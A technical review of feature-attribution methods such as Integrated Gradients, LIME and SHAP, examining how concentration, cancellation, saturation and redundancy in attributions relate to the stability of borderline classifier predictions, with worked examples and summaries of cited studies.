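# Robustness of Feature-Attribution Explanations for Borderline Classifier Predictions

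## Classifier scores, decision thresholds and feature attributions

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning classifier, such as one that sorts loan applications into "repay" and "default" or photographs by kind of animal. An attribution divides a prediction among the features of the input (an income, a word, a pixel) by giving each feature a number for its contribution. Researchers considered using attributions for doubtful cases from early on. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggested in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that eye specialists could consult attributions when grading borderline retinal scans.

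A prediction is borderline when the classifier's score is close to the decision threshold. Readers of its feature attribution may want to learn how easily a small change to the input would have changed the label. It is far from clear that the attribution contains this information, particularly when many features contribute weakly and none is decisive.

### From score to label

Most classifiers first compute a numerical score, then assign a label according to which side of a threshold the score falls on. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, illustrates these steps with a weather forecast. The first step, estimating the chance of rain tomorrow, is a statistical problem, and the second, choosing whether to take an umbrella, is a decision.

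A classifier's score can be expressed as a probability *p*, which runs from 0 to 1, or as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any real value and equal zero when *p* = 0.5. Log-odds are easier to work with here because logistic regression and the last layer of most neural networks compute them as sums. Unless stated otherwise, "score" means the log-odds of the predicted class.

A two-class prediction with log-odds 0.5 has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62. The usual threshold is a probability of 0.5, or log-odds 0, so the input gets the positive label with a margin of 0.5, the amount by which its log-odds exceed the threshold. The margin depends on the threshold as much as on the model, and according to scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*, the default threshold may not suit the task. If a bank raised its threshold to a probability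 of 0.7 (log-odds 0.85), an applicant with log-odds 0.5 would get the negative label.

A given increase in log-odds changes the probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1, an effect called saturation. Increasing the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing them from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993.

With more than two classes, a typical network computes one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is then the difference between the highest and second-highest logits.

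### What an attribution divides up

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features. They propose an all-black image for image classifiers and all-zero word vectors for text models. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives an empty string as a typical baseline for a text sentiment classifier. Other common choices are the average of the training data or a set of inputs drawn from it. The base value is the model's score at the baseline, or its average score when the baseline is a set of inputs.

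Many methods aim for a property called completeness, which ties the contributions to the score:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

Here *f* is the score, *x* the input, *x′* the baseline, *d* the number of features and φᵢ the contribution of feature *i*. A positive contribution supports the predicted class and a negative one opposes it. The same property is called efficiency in work on Shapley values, and is also known as "summation to delta" and "local accuracy".

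Suppose the score is 0.5 and the base value is −1.5. The contributions in a complete attribution then sum to 2.0. If the analyst attributes the probability instead, the total is 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44, and the split among features can also change. Both conventions are used. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote their definition for outputs between 0 and 1, whereas the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit.

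The baseline matters at least as much as the scale. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both attributions are correct, but they explain the prediction relative to different baselines.

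### How the main methods compute contributions

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It deletes one feature, recomputes the score and records the drop. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write the drop as *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*) and note that the method requires one run of the model per feature. The drops need not add up to the model's output. In one of their examples, the function is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and the input is (2, 3, 4), so the output is 24. Setting any one factor to zero reduces the output by 24, so the three contributions add up to 72.

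Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that feature, instead of deleting the feature. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the feature moves a little. One backward pass through a network gives the gradients for all features, so the method takes very little compute. But a gradient measured at one point may not hold elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues show this failure with a function of one feature, *x*, that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, even though it alone produced the rise.

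Their own method, Integrated Gradients, repairs this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable α marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along the line gives the total change in the score. In the flat-function example, the single feature now gets its full credit of 1. Software approximates the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if the error is too large.

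LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a prediction without using the classifier's gradients. It switches off random subsets of the input's words or image patches and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which parts were on, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The fitted coefficients are the parts' contributions, and the user sets a limit *K* on how many can be nonzero.

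The original LIME fits probabilities. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting logits instead, but argues that the coefficients then describe changes further removed from the model's final decision. This objection matters little for questions about margins, because each probability threshold corresponds exactly to a log-odds threshold, and log-odds still separate predictions clearly when their probabilities are all close to 0 or 1.

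Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Write *v*(*S*) for the score when only the features in the set *S* are present, and *N* for the set of all *d* features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

If features are added one at a time, the formula gives the change in the score when feature *i* is added, averaged over all possible orders. Completeness holds because in every order the changes add up to the difference between the score and the base value.

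An exact calculation needs the score for all 2^*d* subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a framework that includes practical estimators. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, is in effect LIME with the altered copies weighted so that the regression returns Shapley values. LIME's own weighting does not guarantee completeness. Kernel SHAP normally uses a sample of the subsets, so its output can vary between runs.

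Most models cannot run with a blank input, so an analyst must choose how to represent an "absent" feature. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three conventions. The analyst can insert a fixed baseline value, average over values drawn from the whole dataset, or average over values that are plausible given the features still present. When features are correlated, the second and third conventions can give different Shapley values.

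Complete methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to *x*₁, while Shapley values attribute ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

### The linear case

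For a linear score, *f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, nearly all of this disagreement disappears. With a fixed baseline the contribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

that is, its weight times its displacement from the baseline. Putting feature *i* back to its baseline value lowers the score by exactly this amount, which settles leave-one-out. The slope is *w*ᵢ everywhere on the line, so the integral in Integrated Gradients is just *w*ᵢ. The change on arrival is the same in every order, so the Shapley average has nothing to average. Gradient times input agrees when the baseline is zero. LIME agrees too, provided that it fits the score, keeps every feature and applies no penalty. If absence means averaging over the data, the mean of the feature takes the place of *x′*ᵢ.

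Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between a feature's contribution to a prediction and the prediction's sensitivity to that feature. Their example is a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. If someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment dominates. But an extra dollar in the second adds almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. This sensitivity, or slope, directly affects the flip distance, the size of the smallest change that alters a label, while a contribution depends on both the slope and how far the feature is from the baseline.

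Real networks are sometimes nearly linear. Ancona and colleagues found that their methods gave equivalent results on a shallow network that classified film reviews. Such agreement is not typical, though. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Three questions that share the word "stability"

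A prediction is stable if its label stays the same under a stated kind and size of input change. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to copies of an image, and the classifier mislabelled about half of them.

Explanation stability means that the attribution stays similar when the input changes slightly. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) constructed pairs of images that look alike and receive the same label but have very different attributions.

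Rerun variation is the difference between attributions that an analyst computes twice for the same input. It has two sources. The first is random sampling inside the attribution method. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each input and treated each contribution as a distribution instead of a single value. The second is retraining the model. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of neural networks that plan vehicle routes, copies of a model trained from different random seeds agreed on the most important stop only about half the time.

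A classifier's feature attributions can change a lot when its prediction barely does, and vice versa. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), noise on the image of a handwritten digit barely moved the predicted probability, but the explanations from LIME and from occlusion (leave-one-out for image regions) changed dramatically. With a linear score that has a margin of 0.01, a tiny change of input can flip the label while the contributions to the original class hardly move.

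Kiourti and colleagues object that the usual tests of explanation stability treat two inputs as similar because they look similar, even when the model's outputs for them differ considerably. A changed attribution may then correctly reflect a changed output. They propose comparing only inputs that are close together and have nearly the same logit for the predicted class. This matters especially for borderline predictions, where small input changes are most likely to move the score across the threshold.

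### What counts as a small change

Whether an attribution can warn of a label flip depends on which small change one has in mind. Four kinds recur in the literature:

- a slight shift of every feature at once, often in the worst possible direction
- a larger change to one feature, or to a chosen few
- removal of features, which means replacing them by baseline values or by draws from the data
- random noise, which has a size but no preferred direction

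The kind of perturbation also affects how stable an explanation is. Conti and colleagues describe an experiment by Pawlicki that perturbed inputs by shuffling values, inserting medians or adding Gaussian noise. Shuffling affected SHAP's stability the most.

A linear score with 100 features, each of weight 0.1, and a margin of 0.5 shows how far apart the four can be. Lowering every feature by 0.05 removes the whole margin. To remove it by changing a single feature, that feature would have to fall by 5, a hundred times as far. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on every feature typically moves the score by only about 0.05, a tenth of the margin, because most of the noise cancels. Removing one feature lowers the score by 0.1 times that feature's displacement from the baseline, so the number of removals needed to flip the label depends on the analyst's choice of baseline.

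## How contributions add up to a borderline score

In a complete attribution, the contributions sum to the score minus the base value, and the score equals the decision threshold plus the margin, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=\text{margin}+\text{threshold}-\text{base value}$$

The threshold and the base value are normally the same for all inputs that get the same label, so for those inputs the contributions sum to the margin plus a constant. This total gives no information beyond the classifier's score. Any further information an attribution provides about a borderline prediction must come from how the total is divided among the features.

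### Three attributions with the same margin

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, with a threshold at log-odds 0 and a base value of −0.5. Three 100-word reviews each get a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a 0.62 probability that the review is positive. The contributions in each review sum to 1.0. Half of that sum offsets the negative base value, and the other half is the margin above the threshold.

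- **Case A:** one word contributes 1.0 and the others contribute nothing.
- **Case B:** each of the 100 words contributes 0.01.
- **Case C:** one word contributes +4, another contributes −3, and the others contribute nothing.

The first review contains a single mildly favourable word, the second is faintly favourable throughout, and the third combines strong praise with an almost equally strong complaint. To put numbers on these differences, an analyst can first convert each contribution to a share of the total absolute contribution:

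$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_{j}|\phi_j|}$$

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties of explanations, calls this the fractional contribution of feature *i*. The largest share is the top share. The effective number of features comes from the entropy of the shares, *H*, which is higher when the shares are more even:

$$H=-\sum_{i}p_i\log_2 p_i,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=2^{H}$$

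If *k* features have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective number is exactly *k*. With unequal shares it is lower than the number of features that contribute. The cancellation ratio brings back the signs:

$$\kappa=\frac{\left|\sum_i\phi_i\right|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

The cancellation ratio equals 1 when all contributions have the same sign and approaches 0 when large opposing contributions nearly cancel. In case C, the absolute contributions sum to 7, so the shares are 4/7 and 3/7. Their entropy is 0.985 bits, which gives an effective number of 1.98. The cancellation ratio is 1/7.

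| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | one of 1.0 | 100 of 0.01 | +4 and −3 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top share | 1 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Effective number of features | 1 | 100 | 1.98 |
| Cancellation ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Gini index (100 words) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.98 |

None of these figures is a distance to the decision boundary, which also depends on how steeply the score responds to each feature.

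### Measures of concentration

In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used the top share, entropy and effective number on a neural network that predicts how risky people find a motorway scene. They computed Shapley values for the network's inputs, such as relative speed and spacing, ten times per second. As perceived risk rose, the top share increased slightly (by a median of 0.011 per point on a 0–10 scale) and entropy fell slightly. The network predicts a quantity instead of a class, so the result doesn't directly apply to borderline labels.

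A robustness check by He and colleagues is relevant to classifiers. Many tiny contributions can together raise the entropy a lot, so they repeated the analysis after removing contributions below various fractions of the total. The entropy still fell as risk rose.

A tail of tiny contributions can greatly change the effective number and the top share. Suppose the review in case A had 1,000 extra words, half contributing +0.001 and half −0.001. The contributions would still sum to 1.0, and one word would still be a thousand times as influential as any other, but the effective number would rise from 1 to 63 and the top share would fall to 0.5. An effective number of 63 therefore does not mean that 63 features matter about equally.

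Another approach counts the features the model needs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes a measure by Nguyen and Martínez called effective complexity, which is the smallest number of important features that an analyst must keep for the expected loss in performance to stay below a tolerance. Suppose that contributions add up, dropped features return to their baseline values, and the only loss is a changed label. Then one word is enough in cases A and C, but case B requires 51. Unlike the entropy, this measure depends on the margin, but computing it requires running the model on altered inputs.

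The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income or wealth, is an alternative to the entropy. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), applied it to the absolute values of contributions. They wanted to test whether training a network on worst-case input changes gives more concentrated attributions than ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. With the absolute contributions sorted from smallest to largest, *c*₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ *c*₍d₎, the index is

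$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\left(\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}\right)$$

It is 0 when all contributions are equal in size and close to 1 when one of many features has everything.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures of concentration against six criteria, which they explain in terms of wealth. Concentration should fall when a rich person gives some money to a poorer one, and when everyone receives the same extra amount. It should rise when one person becomes vastly richer, and when people with no money join the population. It should stay the same when all fortunes grow by the same factor, and when an identical population joins the first. Only the Gini index met all six criteria.

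The Gini index meets all six criteria, but the effective number is a more direct measure of how many features a borderline label rests on. One criterion requires that duplicating the contributions leave the index unchanged, so ten equal contributions and a thousand equal contributions both score 0, while their effective numbers are 10 and 1,000. Another requires that adding features with zero contribution raise the index, so case C scores 0.98 in a 100-word review but would score 0.07 in one containing only its two decisive words. Its effective number is 1.98 in both. The Gini index is more useful for comparing how unequal the contributions are in inputs of different lengths.

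The two measures can rank a pair of attributions in opposite orders. If one of 100 features has half of the total absolute contribution and the other 99 split the rest equally, the effective number is about 20 and the Gini index is 0.49. If instead 40 features have equal shares and the other 60 have none, the effective number is 40, which indicates a more diffuse attribution, but the Gini index is 0.60, which indicates a more concentrated one. The rankings differ because the single large share strongly affects the entropy, while the 60 zeros strongly affect the Gini index.

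### Conflicting evidence and insufficient evidence

Case C differs from the other two because its features push the score in opposite directions, which concentration measures do not detect. Sharma and Bilgic (2017) studied this difference in *Evidence-Based Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next, so that the classifier learns from as few labels as possible. A common strategy, uncertainty sampling, picks the example closest to the decision boundary.

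Sharma and Bilgic pointed out that an example can be near the boundary because the evidence is either conflicting or insufficient. In their medical illustration, the evidence conflicts when one laboratory test strongly suggests heart disease and another strongly suggests its absence, and it is insufficient when none of the tests is conclusive. Uncertainty sampling treats both kinds of patients alike.

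They worked mainly with naïve Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent of each other within each class. Each feature value has a likelihood ratio, its probability in the positive class divided by its probability in the negative class. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the positive class. Sharma and Bilgic multiplied all the ratios above 1 to get the total positive evidence, *E*₊. They inverted the ratios below 1 and multiplied those to get the total negative evidence, *E*₋. The classifier predicts the positive class when

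$$\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}\cdot\frac{E_+}{E_-}>1$$

where the first fraction compares how common the two classes are.

Taking logarithms turns this rule into the sum of contributions used above. The logarithm of the first fraction is the base value, and the logarithm of each likelihood ratio is a contribution. Sharma and Bilgic ranked the most uncertain examples by the product *E*₊ × *E*₋ to tell conflict from insufficiency. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the absolute contributions, which is the denominator of the cancellation ratio. For a given sum of contributions, a larger product therefore means a lower cancellation ratio.

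In the three film reviews, the product is about 1,100 (*e*⁷) for case C and about 2.7 (*e*) for cases A and B. By this standard, A and B have equally little evidence, although one depends on a single word and the other on a hundred. Concentration and conflict are separate properties, and an attribution can be both diffuse and conflicting. For instance, 500 contributions of +0.008 and 300 of −0.01 also sum to 1.0. Their effective number is about 795, but their cancellation ratio is 0.14, the same as in case C, so a long list of weak contributions does not show that the evidence is weak overall.

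#### Experiments in active learning

Sharma and Bilgic tested the distinction on eight public datasets, including spam detection and California house prices. Each run began with 10 labelled examples and added more one at a time, up to 500 additional examples. At every step the algorithm took the 5, 10 or 20 most uncertain examples from a random sample, then chose either the one with the most conflict or the one with the least evidence.

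Choosing conflicting examples beat ordinary uncertainty sampling on at least six of the eight datasets, measured by AUC (how well the classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones). Choosing examples with insufficient evidence did worse than ordinary sampling on seven. On the California housing data, the conflict strategy needed 59 labels to reach an AUC of 80% and ordinary sampling needed 199, while the insufficient-evidence strategy had not reached 80% after 500. However, the conflict strategy lost on AUC on a thyroid-disease dataset, and the insufficient-evidence strategy won on Hiva, another of the eight.

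Sharma and Bilgic's explanation has implications for borderline predictions generally. They showed mathematically that simple naïve Bayes models with two features assign a lower probability to encountering a conflicting example than to encountering one with insufficient evidence, meaning that the training data contain less support for the conflict. They then simulated a model with ten features and sampled many sets of parameters that were plausible given the same training data. Uncertain examples with more total evidence had more variable predictions, with rank correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. In one pair, both examples had an average predicted probability of 0.49, but the variance was 0.10 for the conflicting example and 0.05 for the other.

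The three reviews show why this can happen. If retraining the model changed each contribution independently by about 10% of its size, the score would typically move by 0.5 in case C, which is the entire margin. It would move by 0.1 in case A and by only 0.01 in case B, where a hundred small changes mostly cancel.

The distribution of contributions can add information that the margin lacks. When two predictions have the same margin, a retrained model is more likely to change the label of the one with more cancellation. This finding concerns changes to the model and does not necessarily hold for changes to the input. It also comes from naïve Bayes models, most of them trained on a few hundred labels or fewer. Sharma and Bilgic defined evidence for logistic regression and support vector machines too, but left experiments with those classifiers for future work.

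An input that gives a model conflicting evidence is also not necessarily ambiguous to a person. Sharma and Bilgic asked five people to label 200 film reviews. Half of the reviews gave the model conflicting evidence and half gave it insufficient evidence, and the participants did not know about the two groups. They took a few seconds longer on the conflicting reviews, but the difference was not statistically significant, and four of the five were about equally accurate on both groups.

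Later work on active learning made similar distinctions without using individual features. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* (2020) trains a network to output the amount of evidence for each class, then separates vacuity, a lack of evidence, from dissonance, a conflict between strong pieces of evidence. Hoarau (2023) separates discord, how much information contradicts itself, from non-specificity, or imprecision, and allows for uncertainty in the labels that people provide. These methods can detect conflict in a prediction, but finding which features conflict still requires an attribution.

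### What normalising and absolute values remove

Concentration measures discard some information by design. Hurley and Rickard require that multiplying all values by a constant leave the result unchanged, and they treat it as basic that the result depends only on the values' magnitudes, not their order. A concentration measure applied to attributions therefore discards the margin, the signs of the contributions and which features they belong to.

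Dividing by the total absolute contribution removes information about the margin. If the single contribution in case A were 5.0 instead of 1.0, the score would be 4.5 and the probability 0.99, so the prediction would no longer be borderline. The top share, effective number, Gini index and cancellation ratio would not change. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), a machine-learning study in topology, normalises attributions before averaging them over several training runs, so that the few runs with the largest contributions don't dominate the average. For a single prediction, however, a concentration figure is little evidence of stability unless the margin is reported with it.

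Taking absolute values removes the signs. Changing the contributions in case C from +4 and −3 to +4 and +3 raises the score from 0.5 to 6.5 without affecting any of the concentration measures. The cancellation ratio changes from 0.14 to 1, but it doesn't show whether the positive or negative contributions have the larger total. With a base value of 2.0 and a single contribution of −1.5, the score is again 0.5 and the ratio is 1. Here the only contributing feature opposes the predicted label, which depends entirely on the base value.

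Reporting the base value and the separate totals of positive and negative contributions avoids both problems. In case C these are −0.5, +4 and −3, and a reader can use them to calculate the score, the margin and the cancellation ratio. An explanation can also include the effective number to describe how widely the contributions are spread.

### Disagreement between measures on image classifiers

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared concentration measures on real image classifiers while testing a new attribution method, ERIG. Their aim was to make attributions less sensitive to imperceptible changes in an image. Like Integrated Gradients, ERIG moves from the baseline to the input in small steps. At each step it divides the change in the score among the features, using weights that sum to one:

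$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient for feature *i*, and τ is a "temperature" that the analyst sets. Because the weights sum to one, the contributions always sum to the total change in the score. Myana and colleagues report that, on the ImageNet photographs, ERIG's attributions were about 55 times as stable under small random input changes as the next-best method's, averaged over six networks and three stability measures.

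The temperature also determines how concentrated the attribution is. At a very high temperature, all the weights are nearly equal, so dividing a total of 1.0 among 100 features gives each about 0.01, which is case B, regardless of how the classifier works. At a very low temperature, each step goes almost entirely to the feature with the steepest gradient, and the result can look like case A. Two analysts using the same method at different temperatures could therefore describe the same prediction in opposite ways.

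Squaring the gradients can also hide conflict. Suppose the score in case C is linear and each of the two decisive words moves from 0 to 1, so their gradients are +4 and −3, while the other 98 words have gradients of 0. Integrated Gradients gives the two words contributions of +4 and −3. ERIG, at the temperature of 3 that Myana and colleagues recommend, gives them about +0.64 and +0.06. Because ERIG gives a positive weight even to a gradient of zero, it spreads the remaining 0.30 over the other 98 words, which do not affect the score. The contributions still sum to 1.0, but the strong negative evidence has disappeared and the cancellation ratio is 1.

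Myana and colleagues acknowledge that their method coarsens the signs, and they tested a variant that multiplies each weight by the sign of its gradient. The variant's attributions overlapped better with the object in the photograph, but they were less stable and worse at identifying the pixels that affect the classifier's output. In the example above, the variant assigns +0.64 and −0.06 to the two decisive words and zero to the others. These contributions sum to 0.58 instead of 1.0, so the variant also does not satisfy completeness.

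To compare measures, Myana and colleagues applied six attribution methods to six networks. They computed the Gini index, the entropy of the shares, the entropy of a histogram of pixel brightness, and two measures of how well the attribution map compresses as a JPEG image. ERIG produced the most concentrated maps on all six networks by the entropy of the shares, but IDGI, a related method that weights features by their squared gradients, produced the most concentrated maps on five of the six by the Gini index.

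The two measures differ most clearly for Guided Integrated Gradients, which chooses a path that avoids steep gradients. It had the highest entropy of the six methods on every network, making it the most diffuse, but it was always among the three most concentrated by the Gini index. This may be partly because Myana and colleagues computed the entropy on a greyscale rendering of each map and the Gini index on a different visualisation.

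Even the low entropies correspond to attributions spread over many pixels. Myana and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum, so 1 means a perfectly even distribution. On the ResNet101 network, ERIG scored 0.875 and Guided Integrated Gradients 0.998. For a 224 by 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, these values correspond to effective numbers of roughly 13,000 and 49,000 pixels, so neither map is as concentrated as case A.

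The measures also ignore where the contributions are. Myana and colleagues note that randomly rearranging the pixels of an attribution map leaves both entropies and the Gini index unchanged, even though it turns a recognisable outline into visual noise. Similarly, in tabular data, moving the entire contribution in a loan decision from income to postcode would not change any of these numbers. This problem occurs in practice with IDGI, whose maps were highly concentrated but had the poorest overlap with the object on all six networks, because much of the contribution was in isolated pixels with irregular gradients.

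Myana and colleagues therefore propose measuring the noise in a map directly, by how erratically neighbouring pixels differ. Across the 36 combinations of method and network, this noise measure had rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 with two standard measures of explanation stability. Its correlation with the concentration measures was at most 0.66, or 0.43 without ERIG. These correlations compare methods and networks, not individual images, and concern whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. They do not show whether a prediction with a diffuse attribution is more likely to change its label.

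## When weak contributions are produced by the explanation method

A diffuse attribution can reflect how the classifier works, or it can result from the explanation method, as with ERIG at a high temperature. More common methods can also make strong evidence look weak, mainly because of saturated probabilities, redundant features, credit split among copies or fragments of a feature, and the choice of baseline.

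### Saturated probabilities

Write *z* for the log-odds and *p* for the probability. Differentiating *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) gives

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

for small changes. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.0128 at *p* = 0.987. A word that adds 0.1 to the log-odds therefore moves the probability by about 0.025 at *p* = 0.5 but by only 0.0013 at *p* = 0.987. The same effect looks about 19 times larger in the middle of the scale.

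Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined this effect in typed decision models, which are language models that skip text generation and return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The audit covered seven openly available models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters and used five benchmarks of 300 inputs each. Two benchmarks cover whether one sentence follows from another. The other three cover emergency triage, attempts to hijack a model through its input, and artificial rules that Delaunay planted in the question.

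The main attribution tests used six of the models on 60 sentence pairs and 40 triage notes. Delaunay compared leave-one-out, LIME, Kernel SHAP on probabilities and Kernel SHAP on log-odds, deleting words to represent their absence and using an empty text as the baseline.

One triage note describes a 31-year-old man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. It also mentions reading glasses, allergies, and his arrival by ambulance at a relative's insistence. A model with 4 billion parameters gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. These were the top five words by three of the methods:

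| Rank | Leave-one-out (probability) | Kernel SHAP (probability) | Kernel SHAP (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minutes, 0.008 | slurred, 0.154 | droop, 1.09 |
| 2 | droop, 0.007 | ambulance, 0.146 | slurred, 1.07 |
| 3 | glasses, 0.005 | sudden, 0.128 | sudden, 1.01 |
| 4 | arrived, 0.005 | emergency, 0.124 | ambulance, 0.89 |
| 5 | insistence, 0.004 | droop, 0.105 | emergency, 0.83 |

Every leave-one-out drop is below 0.01, so a reader who saw only that column might conclude that the prediction didn't depend on any particular word. Saturation, which Delaunay blames, explains the size of the drops but not their order. Probability always rises with log-odds, so leave-one-out ranks the words in the same order on both scales. Removing "minutes" lowers the log-odds by about 0.5, and removing "glasses" lowers them by about 0.3. These effects are no longer tiny, but "glasses" still outranks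 "slurred". Redundancy better explains the odd order, since the note still describes a stroke after any one word is removed.

Kernel SHAP averages differences over many subsets of words, so the scale can change the order of the contributions as well as their sizes. In this note, the log-odds version ranked the three stroke words first, and the probability version did not. Across the 100 inputs, however, both versions clearly beat leave-one-out at finding the words whose deletion lowered the prediction most, and neither was clearly better than the other.

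Saturation is mainly a problem for confident predictions. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5, the usual threshold, so saturation can't explain small leave-one-out drops for predictions there. Saturation can affect a borderline prediction if the threshold is extreme, such as when a hospital acts only on probabilities above 0.98. It can also affect Shapley values and Integrated Gradients at any threshold, because both methods use the model's output far from the input, where the probability may be close to 0 or 1.

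### Redundant features

Suppose a function outputs 1 if at least one of ten cues is present, and 0 otherwise. When all ten are present, removing any one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives every cue a contribution of zero. Shapley values give each cue 0.1, because only the first cue added in each ordering raises the output. Neither result shows that any single cue would have been enough to produce an output of 1.

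Two other functions have the same Shapley values as the any-cue rule. One adds 0.1 for each cue, and the other outputs 1 only if all ten are present. With a threshold of 0.95, all three also have a margin of 0.05. Removing one cue flips the label for the sum and the all-ten rule, but the any-cue rule keeps its label until the last cue is removed. A label with ten equal contributions and a small margin can therefore be either very fragile or very robust.

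#### Planted rules

Delaunay's planted rules test redundancy in real models. Each note described a routine complaint, but the question included an overriding rule, such as to treat the case as an emergency if the note contained the code word "saffron". An OR rule applied if at least one of two or three code words appeared, and an AND rule applied only if two code words both appeared. Delaunay explained only cases in which the model had followed the rule, so a good attribution should rank the code words highest. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were code words, pooled over six models.

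| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP (probability) | Kernel SHAP (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| OR, two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| OR, three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AND, two words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Leave-one-out and LIME did badly only on the OR rules. LIME may have done badly there because it gives more weight to copies close to the original, which usually still contain another code word. Kernel SHAP found the words equally well on both scales, so testing many subsets helped, rather than switching to log-odds.

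Finding the code words does not reveal the rule, because Shapley values divide credit equally under both OR and AND. An analyst can distinguish the rules by measuring the interaction between two words, *a* and *b*:

$$I_{ab}=v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)$$

Here *v* is the model's output when only the listed words are present. The interaction is −1 for an ideal OR rule, +1 for an ideal AND rule and 0 for a sum. This test takes four runs of the model, and it gave the correct sign in 98 to 100% of cases when Delaunay supplied the true pair of code words.

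Delaunay also tried a harder version, in which the method had to find the interacting words among the five that ranked highest. Switching from probability to log-odds raised the success rate from 88% to 98% for two-word OR rules and from 83% to 96% for three-word ones. For AND rules it lowered the rate from 100% to 91%. The log-odds scale separates probabilities near 1, which helps with OR rules, but it also exaggerates meaningless differences near 0. Delaunay limited this effect by treating any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, but that still corresponds to log-odds of −9.2.

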